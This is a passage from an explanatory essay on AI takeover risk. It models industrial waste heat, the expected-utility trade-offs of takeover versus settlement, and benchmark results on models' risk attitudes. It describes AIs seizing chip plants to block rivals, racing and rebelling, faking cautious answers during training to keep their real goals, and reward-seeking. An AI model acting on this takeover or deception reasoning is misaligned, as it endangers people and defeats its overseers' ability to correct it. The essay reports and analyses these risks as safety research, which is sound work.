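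Solar panels would heat the planet less than nuclear power, because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight they use anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, ideal panels would add only about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. But they would take up a lot of space. If panels turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they would supply about 40 watts per square metre on average, so covering all the land on Earth would provide 300 times humanity's present power. That is only about eight doublings, and farmland would run out long before then. Shulman suggests that floating platforms could use the oceans too. However, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would make it absorb 340 watts per square metre, more than an atmosphere full of water vapour can radiate.

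The AI could also keep the temperature down with a sunshade in space. Blocking half the sunlight would let industry release an equal amount of heat without warming the planet, but this is only about one and a half doublings more than the amount that would warm an unshaded Earth by 12 degrees. A sunshade would therefore delay the warming, but it would also halve the light that crops grow in.

### How soon growth could reach the limit

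Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. At that rate, it would take about 440 years to match the energy Earth absorbs from sunlight. An automated economy could grow much faster because it could manufacture its own workers. Today a company that builds a second factory has to find people to staff it, which limits how much investment is worthwhile.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how much faster. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. He assumes that robots can replace all human labour and calculates how quickly the system could copy itself. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calls the result the Von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest possible if the economy reinvests everything it makes.

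Binder finds that output would double roughly every year. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for construction delays and gives growth rates of 0.63 to 0.68 a year, or a doubling every 12 to 13 months, if factories run at emergency levels. Output would take 20 months to double if the economy reinvested only half of it, and closer to two years if the economy burned no fossil fuels. These estimates assume 2017 production methods, so better technology would shorten the doubling times.

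Some estimates are much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers it possible for the number of robots to double within months. Shulman notes that the best solar panels, in the sunniest places, now take about eight months to generate the energy used to make them. He expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which would allow energy supply to double every month. Both also point to living things, such as duckweed, which can double its mass in two days. This shows that physics permits fast copying, but industry has to go through steps that living things don't, such as making computer chips and, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out in the case of fruit flies, getting planning approval.

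| Doubling time | Until 0.7°C of warming | Until 12°C | Until added heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years (2% a year) | 210 years | 350 years | 440 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1 month | 6 months | 10 months | 13 months |

The table assumes that energy use grows in step with output. If machines needed only a tenth as much energy for the same work, the economy could double about three more times before reaching each limit. The table also leaves out the slow start that Binder expects because few robots or automated factories exist yet. He estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. With yearly doublings after that, industry would release enough heat for 12 degrees of warming after about 14 years. The oceans would delay the warming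 by a year or two.

Most economists predict that AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to *AI Industrial Takeoff*. Jones and Tonetti give one reason. In their model every task is essential, so the tasks that machines do badly limit total output, however cheap everything else becomes. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do those tasks. If only one task in 20 still needed humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is about four doublings, well short of the heat limit, so his argument also requires machines to learn the remaining tasks by then.

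*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92. The 80-year gap comes from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of mental work, and that the supply of computing grows by 22 per cent a year. If computing doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. Physical work could well delay the boom by decades, but this example is weak evidence for a delay of 80 years.

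### Moving out before the heat builds up

On Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury, the swarm of solar collectors would produce as much power as humanity now uses after about 11 years, and as much as Earth absorbs from the sun after about 20. An economy on Earth that followed Binder's path would release dangerous amounts of heat after 14 years. If an AI began both projects at once, Earth could become deadly before the swarm was large enough to replace it. The AI would also have to get a working factory to Mercury before the Mercury schedule could begin. Faster technology would shorten both projects, so monthly doublings would not necessarily lengthen the time between the two dates.

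An AI that wanted to spare people could stop expanding on Earth early and send all later growth into space. Suppose it stops at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which is 60 times today's power use and warms the planet by 0.7 degrees. From then on, it ships every addition to its industry off the planet, but only a share *q* of each survives the move, because launching it and adapting it to space use up the rest. If factories in space multiply as fast as factories on Earth would have, the AI eventually has *q* times the industry it would otherwise have had. With a doubling time of D, it is behind by

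D log₂(1/q)

If half of each addition survives, the AI loses one doubling time. If only a tenth survives, it loses 3.3 doubling times, which is a little over three months if industry doubles monthly and more than three years if it doubles yearly. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month. On this model, his guess fits monthly doublings and an easy move into space, but it is too optimistic if industry doubles yearly. Even a three-year delay would put less than a billionth of the reachable universe out of reach.

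Industry on Earth would have enough energy for launches. Even if it were capped at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, it could use a tenth of its power for launches, waste nine tenths of that, and still lift about 6 billion tons a year clear of Earth's gravity. It would be harder to make factories in space multiply as quickly as those on Earth. If the factories in space took twice as long to double, the AI would lose about five more doubling times before industry on Earth would have reached its own limit. It could reduce the loss by moving computers first because, as Shulman points out, chips don't need to be near people and can send their results to Earth by radio.

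### The price of restraint in a race

A single AI in full control could pause for a month and lose only about two parts in 100 billion of everything within reach, but an AI with rivals could lose a large part of its share by pausing that long.

If two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one pauses growth for a month, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If the industries double once a year instead, a month's pause reduces its share only to about 48.6 per cent. Shulman calculates that 12 doublings in a year would make an industry 4,096 times as large, so a country with a year's lead could have robots on the Moon and all the asteroids before others arrived. He is discussing states, but the same arithmetic applies to AIs.

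One AI's restraint would also do people little good. Suppose ten equal AIs share the planet and one stops growing. Heat from the other nine would reach any given high level only about 0.15 of a doubling later than if all ten had kept growing, which is less than two months if industry doubles yearly. The AI that stopped would have given up nearly everything for that delay. Each AI also gets all the output of its own new power stations, while everyone shares the heat.

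All ten might prefer an agreement to slow down together, because a joint pause would leave their shares unchanged. They would need a way to detect and punish cheating. Greenblatt notes that if even some of the AIs wanted to expand fast, they would do so unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. Binder thinks that human governments would face the same problem, since a country that refused automated industry would fall behind one that allowed it. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he also discusses why such restraint is unstable. Shulman is somewhat more hopeful about the great powers, provided they negotiate and set up inspections before the race begins.

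In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He pointed out that growing a couple of days faster barely increases the total resources the AIs can eventually have, but it can greatly increase one AI's share. If Soares is right that one AI would soon gain a decisive lead, the danger from this competition would be brief, and people's survival would depend more on the winning AI's goals.

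### Stopping people from building a rival

People could also build a second superintelligence, which is one of Soares's reasons for expecting the first to kill them. This threat is greatest at the beginning, when everyone's industry is small and on Earth and a new superintelligence could still catch up. It would have little chance against an AI that already held the solar system.

Surveillance would also take a far larger share of the AI's resources at that stage. On present hardware, one AI guard for each person on Earth would need 8 × 10¹³ watts in total, four times the power humanity uses now. The first AI in control could not power them all until its energy supply had doubled twice.

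An AI would have an easier option than guarding or killing everyone, because people can't build a rival without advanced chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host says that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most powerful chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC is the largest manufacturer. An AI that controlled the chip plants and large data centres could stop most attempts to build a rival without harming anyone else. Existing chips would remain a danger, as would any AI that people had already trained and hidden. Soares's argument therefore implies that an AI would have a strong reason to take people's computers early, but a weaker reason to kill people.

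The AI might also need those people for a while. Binder expects more people to work in factories in the first years of a boom, because robots would still be scarce and industrial goods would sell for high prices. People would be most at risk after machines could operate without them but before most industry had left Earth.

### What is already in short supply

AI companies were already competing for chips in 2024. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that year that Nvidia's H100 AI chip cost about $30,000. Much of that price was markup, because so many companies were trying to buy at once.

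Chipmakers have plenty of silicon but too few fabrication plants, which take years to build. The plants are also expensive. By Shulman's figures, TSMC, the leading manufacturer, took in about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so a full year's revenue would not have been enough to replace it all. An AI trying to double its chip supply every year would face the same shortage of plants, at least at first.

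Electricity is a smaller constraint worldwide, though it can be severe near a large data centre. The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. That is an average of 47 billion watts, less than a four-hundredth of humanity's total power use. Solar farms supplying 10 watts per square metre could produce that much on about 4,700 square kilometres, or one part in 30,000 of Earth's land. Data centres compete with people for grid connections and suitable sites long before they use up a noticeable share of the planet.

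The companies buying these chips are run by people who want to sell AI services. Their demand is evidence of how long physical industry takes to expand and of who goes without in the meantime, but it is not evidence that AI systems themselves want chips or power.

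## Whether an AI would ever have enough

The shortage on Earth would end once an AI had moved most of its industry into space. How much it then left for people would depend partly on how much it valued one more star or galaxy. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives the value an agent places on each amount of resources. The same function determines which gambles the agent accepts, so it also affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover.

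### Three agents and two offers

Suppose 10²² stars are available, which is within Ord's range for the affectable universe. An AI can either attempt a takeover, which gives it all of them with probability *p* and a single star if it fails, or accept a settlement that gives it a smaller number of stars for certain.

An AI with linear returns values every star equally. If people offer it one galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, it gambles on a takeover whenever the probability of success, *p*, is above 10¹¹/10²², or one in 100 billion.

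With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same value. If the AI counts from one star, the whole supply is worth 22 to it and a galaxy is worth 11, so an AI offered a galaxy would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 50 per cent. An offer of 1 per cent of everything, or 10²⁰ stars, is worth 20, and the AI would turn it down only if its chance of a successful takeover was above 91 per cent.

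The third kind of AI has a goal it can fully meet, say with a million stars. Both offers fully meet that goal, so the AI has nothing to gain by gambling.

| Returns | Chance of success needed to refuse one galaxy | Chance needed to refuse 1% of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 91% |
| None beyond a million stars | It never refuses | It never refuses |

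The figures for logarithmic returns depend on what the AI would have left after a defeat. If it would keep only a kilogram of matter, and an average star has a mass of 10³⁰ kilograms, the required chances of winning rise to 79 and 96 per cent. An AI that expected defeat to leave it with nothing would never gamble, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. For the linear AI, the difference between keeping a star and keeping a kilogram is too small to matter.

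An AI with a limited goal might still attempt a takeover to make its success more certain. If it thought a settlement had a 99 per cent chance of lasting and a takeover had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would choose the takeover, even if it needed only a few stars.

### What a larger universe changes

The next table varies the supply and keeps the two offers.

| Stars within reach | 1% of everything, linear | 1% of everything, logarithmic | One galaxy, linear | One galaxy, logarithmic |
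|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1% | 83% | 10% | 92% |
| 10¹⁷ | 1% | 88% | 1 in a million | 65% |
| 10²² | 1% | 91% | 1 in 100 billion | 50% |

If people offer a fixed share of resources, a larger universe makes the logarithmic AI more willing to settle, as in Drexler's example, and makes no difference to the linear one. So abundance weakens the motive for takeover only when returns diminish and the offer grows with the universe. If people can offer no more than a fixed amount, such as one galaxy, a larger universe makes takeover more tempting to both, though the temptation grows much more slowly for the logarithmic AI. An AI with a limited goal avoids this problem once the offer is large enough to meet that goal.

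Diminishing returns would also reduce what an AI lost by sparing people after a takeover. If a logarithmic AI owned all 10²² stars and gave up a small share of them, it would lose about a fiftieth as much of its total value as a linear AI giving up the same share. But diminishing returns wouldn't help people while industry was still on Earth. A tenfold increase is worth the same to the logarithmic AI at any size, so growing from a tenth of Earth's industry to all of it would matter as much as growing from a tenth of the reachable galaxies to all of them.

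### Impatience

So far, a star has been worth the same whether the AI gets it now or in ten billion years. Suppose instead that the AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, and that it expands at the speed of light. A star at a distance of *d* light years is then worth about e^(−0.01*d*) of a star today. If there are *n* stars in each cubic light year and the yearly discount is *r*, all the stars it could ever reach are together worth

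8πn / r³

stars today. With 0.004 stars per cubic light year, roughly the density near the Sun, this comes to about 100,000 stars, nearly all of them within 1,500 light years. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and the AI would not give up a single watt today to own all of it.

Such an AI has little reason to seize the universe, but even a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 per cent of everything it values, or roughly 80 stars. Greenblatt adds in a Redwood Research post that a slow takeover is worth even less to an impatient AI. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a takeover that took ten years would lose more than 60 per cent of its value.

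To care much about galaxies 10 billion light years away, an AI would have to discount the future by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, a month's delay would reduce the value it places on them by less than one part in 100 billion, which is less than it would lose to the expansion of the universe. An AI that has a single steady discount rate and wants the distant galaxies therefore can't be too impatient to spare people. But an AI with several goals could be patient about some and impatient about others, and rivals could make even a patient AI hurry.

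### Satisficers and limited goals

Yudkowsky expects modest goals to be unstable. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough. In the essay that MIRI republished, he points out that building a second AI that maximises the same goal would also be good enough for a satisficer and might take the least effort, just as a lazy person with access to genies might create a very energetic one to do the work.

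This is a good objection to satisficing as a safety plan, because a satisficer has no reason to prefer a harmless option to a harmful one when both are good enough. The objection applies less well to an agent that maximises a utility function with an upper limit. That agent wants the highest possible chance of getting what it needs, so it would avoid creating a powerful successor whose goals might interfere.

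Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs towards a function of this kind:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility keeps rising with wealth but never exceeds 1. With α at 0.01, $100 gives a utility of 0.63 and $400 gives 0.98, so the AI would value having the entire universe only slightly more than having $400.

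In Forethought's example, an AI with this function has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in a rebellion and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it what they promise. Cooperation is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds when the payment *x* is about $394. If the AI discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of around 10 cents a day. An AI with linear returns and the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. Even if α were 10,000 times smaller, $3.94 million would be enough. Developers could use such payments to persuade an AI to reveal that it has the wrong goals, or to do safety research.

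An AI can also be too averse to risk. With a much larger α, it might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for $394 that it would probably get. The scheme also fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid. Forethought therefore intends the scheme for AIs that could still lose, and hopes they would help people align later, more powerful AIs.

Forethought argues that nothing would push an intelligent AI to abandon, on reflection, a preference for a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the universe, even though that preference looks foolish. The AI's preferences are consistent, so nobody could exploit it with a cycle of trades. They also don't change as it grows richer. An AI with logarithmic returns prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 only if it has less than $80, whereas one with Forethought's function and α at 0.01 prefers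 the $40 at any level of wealth. It would turn down even a thousand such gambles together, while many other cautious agents would accept the set because the wins and losses average out.

That answers the worry that such an AI would argue itself out of its preferences, but developers would still have to instil those preferences. Yudkowsky thinks training is more likely to produce unlimited goals because they are simpler. He argues that a goal covering the whole world needs extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. Forethought considers its function only slightly more complex than a linear one, and concedes that it is hard to predict which would be simpler by formal measures.

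### One unlimited goal among many

Yudkowsky argues that a single unlimited goal among a hundred is enough to make an AI enclose the Sun. He is right if the other 99 goals don't conflict with it. Whether the unlimited goal would also make the AI gamble on a takeover depends on how much weight the AI gives it.

Suppose an AI has 100 goals. Ninety-nine are worth 1 each when met, and one galaxy would meet them all. The value of the hundredth rises in proportion to the number of stars the AI gets, reaching 1 if it gets all 10²². A settlement that gives the AI one galaxy is worth just over 99, and a successful takeover is worth 100. If a failed takeover left every goal unmet, the AI would need a 99 per cent chance of success to attempt one. But if the hundredth goal were worth up to a million, the AI would attempt a takeover with about a one in 10,000 chance of success.

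An AI whose goals were mostly limited might therefore avoid conflict with people while it could still lose. Once it was secure, it would have a use for Earth's sunlight because of its unlimited goal, and people would have to rely on one of its other goals including some concern for them.

Limited goals could also be a commercial disadvantage. Yudkowsky expects developers to replace any modest AI with a more ambitious one. But developers need AIs that work hard on difficult problems, not AIs that want unlimited resources. Forethought proposes tying an AI's pay to the reward it earns in training, so that an AI with limited wants would do best by performing as well as it could. This would work only where people can judge the quality of the work, which is hard for much safety research.

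Forethought suggests that people rarely try to take over the world in large part because they are cautious about resources. Yudkowsky would answer that people rarely have the chance. He writes of someone who seems to lack ambition that "Nobody has actually offered him the universe", so we can infer little from that person's behaviour about what he would do with it.

### Selection among settlers

Even if the first AI to leave Earth had modest goals, competition among its descendants might favour greedier ones. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new stars. The number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

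G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources after setting up its launcher, C is the price of each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to arrive.

If G is above 1 at the leading edge of settlement, the colonies there have resources to spare. Some can use them to leave sooner or fly farther, and their descendants become the new leading edge. This continues until G falls to 1. Each colony at the edge then spends everything it has on seeds, on average only one seed per colony survives, and settlers who stop to use their resources for anything else fall behind.

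Sturdy seeds are also very valuable in the model. If one in a trillion ordinary seeds survives a journey, one in a million would survive if they could penetrate twice as far, and one in a thousand if they could penetrate four times as far.

This is a serious argument against relying on limited goals, because a colony that stops expanding when it has enough leaves the next star to a colony that keeps going. But the argument holds only if the colonists' values vary, each colony is free to follow its own values, nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, and the process lasts long enough for selection to work.

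*Space races* questions the last condition. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go directly to distant galaxies, so two or three generations are enough to reach everything. A single AI could also build every probe with the same goals and design them to resist change. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accepts that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Selection is therefore a stronger threat to limited goals if many independent AIs leave Earth than if one AI controls the departure.

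Hanson's model predicts that settlers would leave large regions of unused resources behind the frontier, because the few who remain there hurry to catch up instead of starting slow extraction projects. This is little reassurance for people on Earth, because in the cases Hanson could solve, colonists with the favoured preferences would not leave the solar system until growth there had begun to slow. They would build up industry around the Sun first, when people were most exposed to it.

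### What current models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how AI systems value resources by offering them gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens of an imaginary currency or nothing, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. An agent with linear returns should switch from the gamble to the guaranteed amount when that amount reaches about 10.

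OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.6 on average and GPT-5.1 at 9.3. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.5, which counts as exactly linear because the test used only whole numbers. Most other recent models were also close to linear, but the choices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were more cautious and varied more with the wording.

The trend looks worrying because linear returns make an AI willing to gamble for the universe. But Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models simply calculate the average payouts and choose the larger one. Older models moved closer to linear when the prompt asked them to reason first, or showed all the options together, which makes the calculation easier. If that explanation is right, the result is better evidence of how models solve a puzzle than of what they want.

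The models also became less linear as the stakes rose. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of the average each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
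| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Linear returns | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithmic returns | 13% | 13% |

The last two rows are calculated for an agent that owns nothing else. The logarithmic figure is √(0.5 × 1.5), or about 0.87. At $10 million, the four models were therefore nearer to logarithmic returns than to linear ones. Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to linear throughout.

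Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that the tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores an AI received, which would help it complete future tasks. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious when the cores were for itself, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. Across all the real-world rewards they tried, 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards the certain amount, and the other two were very small. They found no sign that the prospect of more computing power made models take more risks.

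These experiments don't distinguish a dislike of risk from having little use for more. Every gamble had even odds, whereas a takeover might offer a small chance of an enormous gain. The stakes were also tiny by comparison. Measured by energy, the reachable stars are about 10^40 times as large as $10 million worth of today's economy.

### Training AIs to want less

Developers might be able to train models to have the caution they want. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes giving a model a short first-person statement of its character, including that money and computing power have "steeply diminishing marginal utility for me". The statement also specifies Forethought's function with α at 0.01. The training includes choices in which the gamble is better, such as a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5, so that the model doesn't just learn to prefer certainty.

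*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the safe, cooperative option 2.45 per cent of the time when the stakes were astronomically high. After training on small stakes, it did so between 46 and 67 per cent of the time, depending on the method. The effect carried over at least partly across 98 powers of ten, and the model did not score significantly worse on a test of general knowledge.

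That range more than covers every star in the affectable universe, but the model was only reading a very large number in a question. Even with the best method, it failed to choose the safe option a third of the time. An AI that already wanted a great deal might also give cautious answers during training to keep its real goals. Forethought acknowledges this danger and hopes that developers could teach caution before an AI understood its situation well enough to pretend.

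### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train their models on many kinds of task, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way could learn to do each task well, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural outcome because wanting reward is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about means and ends.

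Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, illustrates the reason. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about the grader or relies on a skill specific to that task. A specific skill helps only with similar tasks, while practice at working out what a grader rewards may help with all of them. Training on each new kind of task then reinforces reward-seeking, so it can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. This happens only if reasoning about the grader improves scores and carries over between tasks at least as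 well as the specific skills do. One commenter objected that reasoning about the grader might depend on those skills, in which case training them directly would work better. Another pointed out that abilities that don't involve reasoning about the grader, such as arithmetic, also carry over widely.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader's preferences differed from those of its users or developers. Later versions acted more in line with the grader's preferences. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find this effect.

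A reward-seeking AI could want either limited or unlimited resources. If it wanted only a perfect score on its present task, people could satisfy it with very few resources, and *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing so to let the AI concentrate on useful work. If it wanted to keep its score high forever, it would have a use for defences, backup power and perhaps the whole Sun. Tests of whom a model tries to please can't distinguish between these two goals.

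A model's goals could also change after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs that start out selfish and unambitious could develop shared long-term goals during use, because copies of them can influence one another.
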